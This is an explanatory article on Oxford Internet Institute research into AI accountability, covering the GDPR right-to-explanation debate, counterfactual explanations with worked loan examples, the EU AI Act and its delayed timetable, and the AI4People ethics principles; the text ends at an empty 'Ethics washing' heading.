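# AI governance, accountability and regulation research at the Oxford Internet Institute

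## The institute, its research groups and the laws they studied

The Oxford Internet Institute is a department of the University of Oxford that studies how digital technology affects society, politics and the economy. Andrew Graham, soon to be Master of Balliol College, and the MP Derek Wyatt proposed the institute, and the university founded it in 2001 within its Social Sciences Division. Most of the money to found it came from a foundation set up by the software entrepreneur Stephanie Shirley and from England's public funding body for universities. Much of the institute's work has little to do with AI, such as surveying how Britons use the internet and grading the working conditions of delivery riders.

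Since the mid-2010s, a few of the institute's lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have studied what an organisation owes people when it uses software to make decisions about them. A decision made with little or no human involvement is called an automated decision. The software is often a black box, meaning that the people it affects cannot see or understand how it works, because its owner keeps it secret or the model is too complicated. Two groups did most of this research.

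### The Digital Ethics Lab

Luciano Floridi, the institute's Professor of Philosophy and Ethics of Information, led the Digital Ethics Lab, with Mariarosaria Taddeo, another philosopher, as his deputy. He was running it by 2017, according to *Luciano Floridi*, a speaker biography published that year by the Berlin technology conference re:publica. The launch statement in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Luciano Floridi* describes a very broad field, from algorithms and personal data to cyberconflict, e-health and virtual reality. The lab also promised advice and "strategic options" alongside foundational research. Its best-known contributions to AI governance, the AI4People principles and the capAI audit procedure, are part of its advisory work.

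Floridi left in 2023. That June, Exeter College's *Professor Luciano Floridi to lead Digital Ethics Center at Yale University* (2023) announced that he would join Yale in the autumn as Professor of Cognitive Science and founding director of a new centre on much the same subject. The Oxford institute now lists him as a former professor.

Taddeo stayed, and in September 2023 the university made her Professor of Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies. This is a title of distinction, which Oxford gives to academics it already employs, rather than an established chair with its own endowment. Her recent research is on military and national security uses of AI, rather than its use in loans and job applications. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has funded some of this work.

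### The Governance of Emerging Technologies programme

Legal scholar Sandra Wachter, ethicist Brent Mittelstadt and machine learning specialist Chris Russell coordinate the other group. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on the Governance of Emerging Technologies* sets out their approach as three questions about any new technology: what is legally required, what is ethically desired, and what is technically feasible. For a lender that uses a black-box model, the questions are whether the law obliges it to explain a refusal, whether it ought to explain one anyway, and whether anybody can extract a usable explanation from the model. A legal duty to explain is of little practical use if no method exists for meeting it, and some methods may produce explanations that the law doesn't require.

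The programme's research has three themes: accountability and explainability, bias and fairness, and "data and inferences". The last covers what companies infer about people from their data, as opposed to what people hand over. Wachter has argued for a "right to reasonable inferences" to cover such conclusions. The university announced the programme in the Oxford Internet Institute's *New research to explore governance of emerging technologies* (2019). At that point, the programme brought together four projects already under way at the institute. One was about explaining black-box decisions, another was about the ethical auditing of automated decisions, and two were about inferences, one of them specifically in advertising and financial services.

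Its founding funders were the Miami Foundation, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, Luminate (a philanthropic organisation) and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Wachter's profile at the Oxford Internet Institute also lists the Wellcome Trust, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the health service's technology unit NHSx and DeepMind, the AI developer owned by Google, among her recent funders. DeepMind's support is awkward for a scholar of AI regulation, but most of the funders are charities or public bodies, so it is little more than a reason to check the work with some care.

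The 2019 announcement gave 2022 as the programme's end date, but the institute later listed it as running from January 2019 to December 2024. Wachter's profile, which includes press coverage from as late as November 2025, still lists her as its leader, so December 2024 was probably the end of a funding period rather than of the research.

Wachter is now also Humboldt Professor of Technology and Regulation at the Hasso Plattner Institute, a computer science institute in Potsdam. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, the German foundation behind the professorship, gave her an award worth €3.5 million in 2025.

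In October 2026 the University of Oxford announced its newest venture in the field, a master's degree on governing AI (University of Oxford, *New Oxford MSc tackles the challenges of governing AI*, 2026). The law faculty and the politics department will teach it together, according to the university's course description, *MSc in Law, Governance and Artificial Intelligence*. They supply the course directors and hold equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. The Oxford Internet Institute is not a partner. The first students should start in the 2027–28 academic year.

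### A refused loan under the GDPR

Most of the institute's work on explanation starts from a few provisions in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018.

Suppose a woman in Lyon applies online for a €5,000 loan. The lender's software computes a score from her answers and a credit reference agency's file on her, then refuses her within seconds, without any employee looking at the application. Under the GDPR, she is the data subject, the person whose data are used, and the lender is the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use them.

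Articles 13, 14 and 15 cover what the lender must tell her about her data. Article 13 applies to data the lender collects from her directly, and requires it to give her certain information at the time of collection. Article 14 applies to data from elsewhere, here the credit agency's file, and normally gives the lender up to a month to inform her. Article 15 gives her a right of access, which she can use at any time by asking.

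All three contain the same passage on automated decisions, which requires the lender to disclose that it makes them and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with their significance and likely consequences for the applicant. "Meaningful information" might mean a general description of how the scoring works, which the lender could write before she applied, or an explanation of why it refused her in particular.

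Article 22 is about the decision itself. It gives her a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. If a loan officer had really weighed up her application before refusing it, Article 22 would not apply. Even for fully automated decisions there are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between her and the lender;
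- EU or national law authorises it, and contains suitable safeguards;
- she has explicitly consented.

An online lender will usually rely on the contract or on consent to justify an automated decision. It must then give the applicant suitable safeguards, including "at least" the chance to get a human involved, to put her point of view, and to contest the decision. The list does not include an explanation. The rules are stricter still for especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

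The right to an explanation does appear in Recital 71. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law in which the legislators give their reasons. Recital 71 uses the automatic refusal of an online credit application, like that of the woman in Lyon, as an example of what Article 22 is for, so its drafters had cases like hers in mind. It repeats the safeguards in Article 22 and adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

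The EU's Court of Justice held in the 1998 *Nilsson* case that the preamble to an EU law, which contains its recitals, has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the law's actual provisions. Courts do use recitals to interpret unclear articles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to a more recent EU law, gives the same account and says that authorities, as well as courts, read the articles in light of the recitals.

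So she cannot sue the lender for breaching Recital 71. She can instead argue that Article 22 requires "suitable" safeguards, that the ones it lists are only a minimum, and that the recital shows that a suitable set would include an explanation. The lender will reply that the legislators considered the word "explanation" and left it out of the binding text. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi took up this disagreement in 2017, and their work on it made the group well known.

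### The AI Act

The GDPR gives the applicant rights against the lender. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, instead puts duties on the companies that build and use the scoring system, whether or not anybody complains. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, gives one reason for the new law that resembles the Oxford group's arguments: it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone has been treated unfairly.

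The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by how risky their uses are. It bans some practices outright, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Certain other systems, such as chatbots, only have to meet transparency rules, and the Act leaves the rest largely unregulated.

An AI system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex I lists existing safety laws for products such as medical devices and lifts, and AI is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education and access to essential services. It also lists credit scoring of individuals, and the Commission's overview gives the example of scoring that denies someone a loan. The Act exempts some Annex III systems if they pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people, so credit-scoring systems cannot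 be exempt.

The company that develops the scorer, which the Act calls the provider, will have to manage the scorer's risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, design the system so that people can oversee it, and meet standards of accuracy and security. The lender, which the Act calls the deployer, has lighter duties, including assessing how the system may affect people's fundamental rights.

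Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For credit scoring, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can require an assessment by an outside body.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, but an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them by sixteen months. It was signed on 8 July and came into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date. The timetable is now as follows.

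| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans, and a duty on AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, but not the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material |
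| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, credit scoring among them |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I |

The legislators explained the delay by saying that the technical standards companies were supposed to use to show compliance were not ready, and that several countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

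A high-risk system already on the market on the new date, 2 December 2027, falls under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender could therefore still be refusing people loans in 2029 with a credit-scoring system that has never had to meet the Act's requirements. Lenders do retrain their models, so whether the duties apply will depend largely on how much retraining counts as a significant change.

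*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide with the same name as the law it explains, points out that the amendments were not purely a retreat, since they cancelled nothing already in force and added new bans. They also let more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Under the original Act, only the providers of high-risk systems had this permission. Now the lender has it too, which matters because it is hard to tell whether a system discriminates against a group without knowing who belongs to it.

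### The United Kingdom

When the UK left the EU, it kept the GDPR as a domestic law, the UK GDPR. The two texts were nearly identical on automated decisions until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK version with looser provisions. If the applicant lives in Leeds instead of Lyon, the lender does not need to meet one of the three exceptions to automate the refusal, unless it uses sensitive data. It still has to tell her about the decision and let her respond, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome.

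The AI Act does not apply within the UK, but a British company that sells an AI system in the EU must comply with it there. The UK has no general AI statute. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that the country relies on existing laws and regulators in areas such as data protection, competition, employment and product safety. A government spokesperson conceded that this might not always be enough as AI becomes more capable.

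In October 2026, ministers proposed an addition to a cybersecurity bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. But a dedicated AI law is not imminent. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2 December 2026), the government first wants international agreement on safeguards, which it hopes to get while the UK holds the G20 presidency in 2027.

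## The right to explanation and counterfactual explanations

In June 2016, two months after the EU adopted the GDPR, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman posted a paper predicting that the law would "effectively create" a right to explanation, which would let people ask why an algorithm had reached a particular decision about them. Both were at Oxford, Goodman at the Internet Institute. They derived the right by combining the safeguards in Article 22 with the duty in Articles 13 and 14 to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Journalists and government bodies soon repeated the claim.

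Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied in 2017 that it was wrong.

### The case against the right

Wachter and colleagues began by distinguishing explanations of a system from explanations of a decision. A lender explains its credit-scoring system by saying what types of data it uses, how the rules work in general and what the scores are for. It explains a decision by telling an applicant her own score, which facts about her produced it and how much weight each one had. Before she applies, the lender can explain only the system, although she could work out the result herself if the model is very simple and the lender discloses all of it. After refusing her, the lender can explain both.

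The right under discussion was a right to have a particular decision explained after it was made. Wachter and colleagues looked for it in three places.

Article 22 does not list an explanation among its safeguards; it appears only in the non-binding Recital 71. The authors thought the legislators had left it out of the article on purpose, and the drafting history supports them. The Commission's original 2012 proposal had no right to explanation. The European Parliament then tried to add one to the binding text. The Council, which represents national governments, preferred to put it in a recital, and that is where it appears in the final law.

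Wachter and colleagues argued that a lender has to give the information in Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR before the decision, when it can explain only how its system works. This argument is less convincing when the lender refuses people within seconds, since a notice under Article 14 could easily arrive after the refusal. They conceded that Article 14 was ambiguous on this point.

Their case was harder to make for Article 15, because the applicant can use it after the refusal and the argument from timing fails. They relied on the wording instead. Article 15 refers to the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, which implies consequences still to come and makes little sense for a decision already taken. It also omits Recital 71's phrase about explaining "the decision reached". They also cited the similar right of access in the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which most countries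 had treated as covering only the general workings of a system, with exceptions for trade secrets. They admitted that the wording alone could not settle the matter.

They concluded that the binding articles gave people only a "right to be informed" about how a system works. Even if Recital 71 had been binding, it would have covered only decisions that software made alone and that had serious effects. They accepted that courts might interpret the "suitable" safeguards in Article 22 as including an explanation. They also warned that the GDPR risked being "toothless" and recommended ways to strengthen it before it took effect.

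### The reply from "meaningful information"

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, agreed that no article of the GDPR is labelled a "right to explanation". They argued that Articles 13 to 15 grant one anyway, because a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation. They wanted courts to interpret "meaningful information" functionally, by asking what the person needs the information for. At a minimum, it has to let the person use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision. If a lender tells a loan applicant only that it considers income, debts and time in a job, she can't tell which of them to dispute.

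The two sides disagreed mainly about how to interpret the GDPR. The drafting history is good evidence that the legislators rejected an express right to explanation in Article 22. It is weaker evidence about Article 15, because dropping a clause from Article 22 doesn't narrow Article 15's wording.

In *Slave to the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2017) doubted that a right to an explanation would help people much. They found the GDPR restrictive and unclear about when any such right would apply. They also suspected that the explanations computer scientists were developing might not count as "meaningful information" in the legal sense.

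### Counterfactual explanations

Later that year, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, the same group (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed a way for companies to explain their decisions that does not require anyone to understand the model. They still held that the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation, but thought companies should do so anyway.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a decision to come out otherwise. "Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" gives the example of a lender that tells an applicant it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000, and that it would have lent to her if she earned £45,000. The explanation is meant to help her understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. It shows her that the refusal depended on her income. If she actually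 earns £46,000, the lender has the wrong figure and she has grounds to complain. If the lender's figure is right, she knows what income to aim for.

A counterfactual explanation reveals very little about the lender's model, so the lender has less reason to object that it would give away trade secrets. "Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" calls for companies to provide counterfactuals for favourable decisions as well as refusals, even where an employee took part in the decision, which goes well beyond the GDPR.

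#### The formula

Many different changes might have got the applicant her loan. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest one, an idea they take from philosophers' talk of the "closest possible world". The search amounts to solving

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The applicant's actual data is x, and x′ is an altered version of it. The trained model is f, so f(x′) is the score it would give the altered data, and y′ is the score she needs. The squared term measures how far f(x′) is from y′, and the function d measures how much x′ differs from x. The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the squared term gets. In practice, the program finds the best x′ for a given λ, then raises λ and repeats the search until the score is close enough to y′.

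This search is much like training a model, except that it adjusts the data and holds the model fixed, so standard training software can run it. The search requires access to the model, so the lender has to run it and the applicant has to trust the result.

The difficult part is choosing d. An extra £4 of income is trivial and an extra four years in a job is not, so the raw numbers are no guide. The authors divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much people in the data typically differ on it:

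d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD of income is the median of the gaps between each person's income and the median income. For five people earning £20,000, £24,000, £30,000, £38,000 and £90,000, the median is £30,000 and the gaps are £10,000, £6,000, £0, £8,000 and £60,000, so the MAD is £8,000. The high earner barely affects it. A more common measure of spread, the standard deviation, is about £26,000 for the same incomes, mostly because of that one person. Adding up absolute changes rather than squared ones also tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only one or two features, which makes them easier to understand.

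#### A worked example

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants by adding 2 × income (in thousands of pounds) to 5 × years in the current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 100. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for four years scores 60 + 20 = 80, so she is refused. She would have scored 100 and got the loan if she had earned £10,000 more or been in the job four years longer.

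If the MADs are £8,000 for income and two years for time in a job, the income change has a distance of 10/8 = 1.25 and the job change has a distance of 4/2 = 2. The lender therefore tells her she needed another £10,000 of income. If the MAD for time in a job is four years instead, the job change has a distance of 4/4 = 1, which is less than 1.25, so the lender tells her she needed four more years in her job. The applicant and the lending rule are the same in both cases, but the advice differs because time in a job varies more among the other people in the data.

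Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object to this kind of choice. They group counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that US credit laws require lenders to give, since both highlight some features and withhold others. They argue that such explanations are far more subjective than they look, and that whoever picks the features has a lot of unsupervised power over what the applicant is told.

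Wachter and colleagues had anticipated part of this in their 2017 paper. They called their distance measure only a sensible first choice and recommended giving people several different counterfactuals. That would help here, since the lender could tell the applicant about both the income and the job. But the lender would still choose which counterfactuals to show, and each extra one would reveal a little more of the model.

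The advice can also be wrong, because the method treats income and time in a job as unrelated. If the applicant gets the extra £10,000 by moving to a new employer, her years in the job go back to zero, she scores 80 + 0 = 80, and the lender refuses her again. If she stays and her pay rises by £1,000 a year, each year adds seven points instead of five, and she qualifies in under three years rather than four.

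Wachter and colleagues knowingly left out cause and effect. They argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and that an applicant checking her file for mistakes doesn't need one. They are right about mistakes, since a mistyped income doesn't affect the other entries. But their argument is a poor defence when the aim is the third one, changing the outcome, which is probably the one most refused applicants care about. Later researchers have tried to fix this. One method, as its developers describe it for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, generates a series of feasible actions that lead from the current outcome to the desired one.

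### The law school and diabetes experiments

Wachter and colleagues tested their method on two small neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. One predicted the first-year grades of American law students from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They chose this dataset partly because models trained on it are known to be biased against black students. For five students, they asked what would have to change for the model to predict an average grade, which they set at 0.

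The first attempt used a squared distance with no adjustment for spread. It suggested races such as 0.3 and −1.0, although the data code race as 0 for white and 1 for black. With race restricted to 0 or 1, the program proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 for students whose real averages were 3.7 and 2.7. Switching to the MAD distance solved this, and the program no longer changed the grade averages.

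| Student | Race | Grade average | LSAT score | Predicted grade | Change needed for a prediction of 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | White | 3.1 | 39.0 | 0.17 | LSAT score of 34.0 |
| 2 | White | 3.7 | 48.0 | 0.54 | LSAT score of 32.4 |
| 3 | Black | 3.3 | 28.0 | −0.77 | LSAT score of 33.5, and being white |
| 4 | Black | 2.4 | 28.5 | −0.83 | LSAT score of 35.8, and being white |
| 5 | White | 2.7 | 18.3 | −0.57 | LSAT score of 34.9 |

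Both black students' explanations show that the model used race. The white students' explanations don't mention race, although the same model made all five predictions. Student 5 has a lower grade average and a much lower LSAT score than student 3 but gets a better prediction, and student 5's explanation doesn't indicate why. The paper correctly concludes that a counterfactual which changes someone's race shows that race affected the decision, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show whether it did. It describes large-scale statistical analysis as a better way to find systematic bias.

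The other network estimated the risk of diabetes among women of Pima heritage, a Native American people, from eight variables including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. The counterfactual explanations described what would give each woman a risk score of 0.5, using only values that occurred in the data. One woman would have scored 0.51 with a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3. Another would have needed both a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. These explanations are short and readable, but a patient cannot simply set her insulin level, and glucose and insulin affect each other, so a doctor would still have to turn the numbers into advice.

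The experiments show that the method can produce sensible-looking answers on small models. They did not test whether real applicants or patients understand the answers or can act on them.

Counterfactual explanations also do not protect against a dishonest company. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models on loan and crime data. The models looked fair to an auditor because different groups needed changes of similar size to get a better outcome. But when the inputs were slightly altered, the search for counterfactuals found changes that were up to twenty times easier for a favoured group. Only someone able to examine the model itself would be likely to catch this.

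Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that the prevailing methods for explaining AI often cannot guide people's actions, reveal the actual reasons for a decision, or support moral and legal judgments such as blame. If that is true of counterfactuals, they fail at all three of their original aims. The criticism seems too harsh for simple cases. A lender that uses the rule in the worked example and gives both answers has told the applicant something true and useful. The criticism is much harder to dismiss when hundreds of variables interact.

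According to the University of Oxford's *Towards better governance of emerging technologies*, Google, IBM, Accenture and Vodafone South Africa have acknowledged the team's work in developing products that explain automated decisions. This is the university's own account, and an acknowledgement doesn't show how much of a product came from Oxford or whether any refused customer has received a counterfactual explanation. Google's What-If Tool does let users find the most similar case that got the opposite result, which is similar to a counterfactual explanation, but those users are model developers, not the people affected by the decisions.

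### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The legal argument lasted until 27 February 2025, when the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer in Austria, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit.

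An Austrian court found in 2019 that this broke the GDPR, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling, saying the agency had already told CK enough. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires.

An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* in December 2023, had made this possible. Until then, credit agencies could argue that they only supplied a score and that the lender or phone company made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the other company draws strongly on it. It also interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition that applies without anyone having to object, which settled an ambiguity that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had wanted resolved in 2017.

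In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. Much like Selbst and Powles, the Court reasoned that people cannot properly exercise their right to contest automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them. It also used Recital 71, which the 2017 paper had set aside as non-binding, to help interpret the binding text of Article 15. The paper's main conclusion therefore no longer describes the law. The paper had acknowledged that judges might create the right, although it predicted they would do so through Article 22.

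The agency has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation does not satisfy the right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to a court or regulator, which then decides how much CK may see.

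The Court then suggested something very like a counterfactual explanation. For this kind of profiling, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data "would have led to a different result". The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says only that this "could in particular be appropriate", so it is an option, not a requirement. A single counterfactual about income might also be insufficient, because it would not tell CK what other data the agency had used.

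There is no direct evidence that this passage draws on Oxford's work. The judgment cites no academic work, but Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour, who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union in the case, did cite some in his September 2024 opinion. He lists the 2017 right-to-explanation paper among nine publications that show the range of views on the question, and cites Selbst and Powles for his own functional interpretation. He doesn't cite the counterfactual paper. His closest suggestion to its method is to show the person anonymised examples of similar cases. The judges may have known of the Oxford method, or they may have arrived at a fairly natural idea by themselves.

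### Article 86 and changes to Article 22

Article 86 of the AI Act contains an express right to explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer, such as a lender, makes based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than those that run critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

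Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to explanation. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR provides one for fully automated decisions, so Article 86 will matter most where an employee makes the final decision with the help of a score. According to the 2017 paper, those cases might fall outside the GDPR altogether. For credit scoring, the Article 86 right will probably have little practical use before December 2027, when the postponed high-risk duties begin.

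In November 2025 the Commission proposed a looser wording of Article 22, in a package separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new text would set out when companies may make fully automated decisions, and would let a lender treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even if an employee could have made the same decision. The package would also make it easier to refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. This could affect explanations more than the new Article 22 would, because people like CK obtain explanations through access requests.

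UK courts may take the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment into account but do not have to follow it, and the UK has already replaced its version of Article 22.

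## From ethical principles to an audit procedure

People might want more than an explanation from an organisation that uses AI to make decisions about them. In February 2018 Atomium, a think tank in Brussels, launched a project called AI4People to set out what else they might want and recommend policies to match. Luciano Floridi chaired its twelve-member scientific committee, which published its conclusions that November in *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018). Most members were academics, but the paper also lists affiliations with IBM, the South Korean internet company Naver, and DigitalEurope, a lobby group for the technology industry.

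### Five principles from six documents

Plenty of organisations had already written ethical codes for AI, so the committee combined existing ones instead of starting again. It chose six:

- the Asilomar AI Principles, from a January 2017 conference of the Future of Life Institute;
- the Montreal Declaration, which the University of Montreal launched that November;
- *Ethically Aligned Design*, a treatise by the engineering association IEEE, with 250 contributors;
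- a March 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission;
- five principles from the House of Lords committee on AI, published in April 2018;
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies, academics and campaign groups.

Together these contained 47 principles. The committee sorted them under the four principles of medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice), then added a fifth, explicability.

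| Principle | What it requires | How the documents differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beneficence | AI should promote well-being, preserve dignity and sustain the planet | Montreal includes "all sentient creatures"; IEEE mentions only humans |
| Non-maleficence | AI should not cause harm, by accident or through misuse, and should respect privacy | Asilomar also warns of an arms race and of AI that improves itself |
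| Autonomy | People should choose which decisions to hand over to AI, and be able to take them back | The Lords only rule out giving AI the power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" |
| Justice | AI should help end discrimination, share its benefits and leave social structures intact | Only the European Group defends "solidarity", such as social insurance |
| Explicability | People should be able to learn how an AI system works and who is responsible for it | The terms include "transparency", "accountability" and "intelligibility" |

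Floridi and colleagues found the overlap between the documents "impressive and reassuring", but it is less impressive given how broad the headings are. Almost any ethical demand counts as doing good, avoiding harm, respecting choice or being fair, so the principles were likely to fit.

Floridi and colleagues added explicability because the comparison with medicine leaves it unclear who is the doctor and who is the patient. A small number of people design AI systems that affect nearly everyone else. The people affected need to know how a system works (intelligibility) and who is responsible for how it works (accountability). Floridi and colleagues also thought that the other four principles depended on this one, since nobody can judge whether a system is doing good or harm without some understanding of what it does. They write that all six documents recognise the need for intelligibility and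 accountability, but they cite wording from only five, leaving out the Montreal Declaration.

The committee then made 20 recommendations. They included a framework that would let individuals obtain "a factual, direct, and clear explanation" of important decisions. Floridi had argued a year earlier that the GDPR did not guarantee this. The committee also recommended methods for auditing AI systems for unfair bias, an EU agency that would evaluate AI products much as the European Medicines Agency evaluates drugs, and funding for "lawfully de-regulated special zones" in which companies could test AI.

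### An accurate model that nobody can explain

Suppose a hospital can choose between two models that detect cancer on scans and have the same false alarm rate. One finds 95 of every 100 cancers, but nobody can explain how. The other finds 88 and shows the doctor which parts of the scan it relied on.

Beneficence and non-maleficence favour the more accurate model, which catches seven more cancers in every hundred. Explicability favours the explainable one, as does autonomy if patients want to know the reasons for a diagnosis before they agree to surgery. Justice could favour either model, because the hospital can measure whether the unexplained model misses more cancers in some ethnic groups but would struggle to find out why.

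The five principles are not ranked. The hospital can count missed cancers without understanding either model, which weakens the argument that explicability should take priority because the other principles depend on it. Floridi and colleagues accept that people may hand over a decision for "overriding reasons, such as efficacy", but they do not say whether seven cancers in a hundred would be enough.

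Using the more accurate model is probably defensible if the patient consents and a doctor checks the results, since doctors already prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work. But this conclusion depends on how much the extra diagnoses are worth, and people who accept all five principles could still disagree about that.

### The EU's ethics guidelines

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society, and asked it to write ethics guidelines. Floridi was a member, as were Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi from the AI4People committee.

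In its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence adopted all five AI4People principles and credited the project with having "proposed and justified" them. The group also adopted the word "explicability", noting that other writers normally said "explainability".

The final guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, have four principles.

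| AI4People and the December 2018 draft | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
| --- | --- |
| Beneficence | No equivalent principle |
| Non-maleficence | Prevention of harm |
| Autonomy | Respect for human autonomy |
| Justice | Fairness |
| Explicability | Explicability |

Smuha (2019) coordinated the group for the Commission. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, she lists beneficence among the points that divided its members most. She writes that the group's first theoretical input was the European Group's statement, one of the six documents that AI4People had combined, and that the final principles draw on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The group could therefore have got its principles on harm, autonomy and fairness elsewhere, so their resemblance to AI4People's is weak evidence that AI4People influenced the final text. "Explicability"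 is much better evidence because the term was so unusual.

The guidelines use the four principles to derive seven more concrete requirements, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. Recital 27 of the AI Act lists these seven as non-binding principles, so a little of the Oxford work did reach the Act indirectly, through the guidelines.

After complaints that the draft gave too little help when principles conflict, the group added a section on trade-offs. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, an organisation should not use the system in that form. The hospital would still have to decide for itself whether its trade-off was acceptable.

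### Mittelstadt's objection

Mittelstadt, Floridi's co-author on the right to explanation, challenged the comparison with medicine in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). By then at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviews found that they were converging on a set close to the four principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thought this agreement meant little, because he believed principles work in medicine only under several conditions that AI development lacks.

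Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. An engineer who builds a credit-scoring model works for the lender, whose interests may conflict with the applicant's. Medicine also has a long professional history, with codes of conduct and a fairly settled idea of what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no equivalent tradition.

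Over decades, hospitals, ethics committees and courts have also worked out what the principles mean in practice. They turned "respect autonomy" into consent forms and rules about what a surgeon must tell a patient. AI developers had few proven methods for translating principles into practice. Finally, a doctor who breaks the rules can be sued or lose the licence to practise, whereas a developer who ignored an ethics code usually faced no professional penalty.

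Mittelstadt concluded that shared principles could hide deep political disagreement. A lender and a rejected applicant can both endorse fairness and mean incompatible things by it. He suggested, among other remedies, licensing the developers of high-risk AI and focusing more on the ethics of organisations than on those of individual professionals.

This is a strong case against relying on principles alone. It is weaker against AI4People, whose recommendations included audits, compensation and professional codes with certification, but the objection still applied until someone acted on them.

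### Ethics washing

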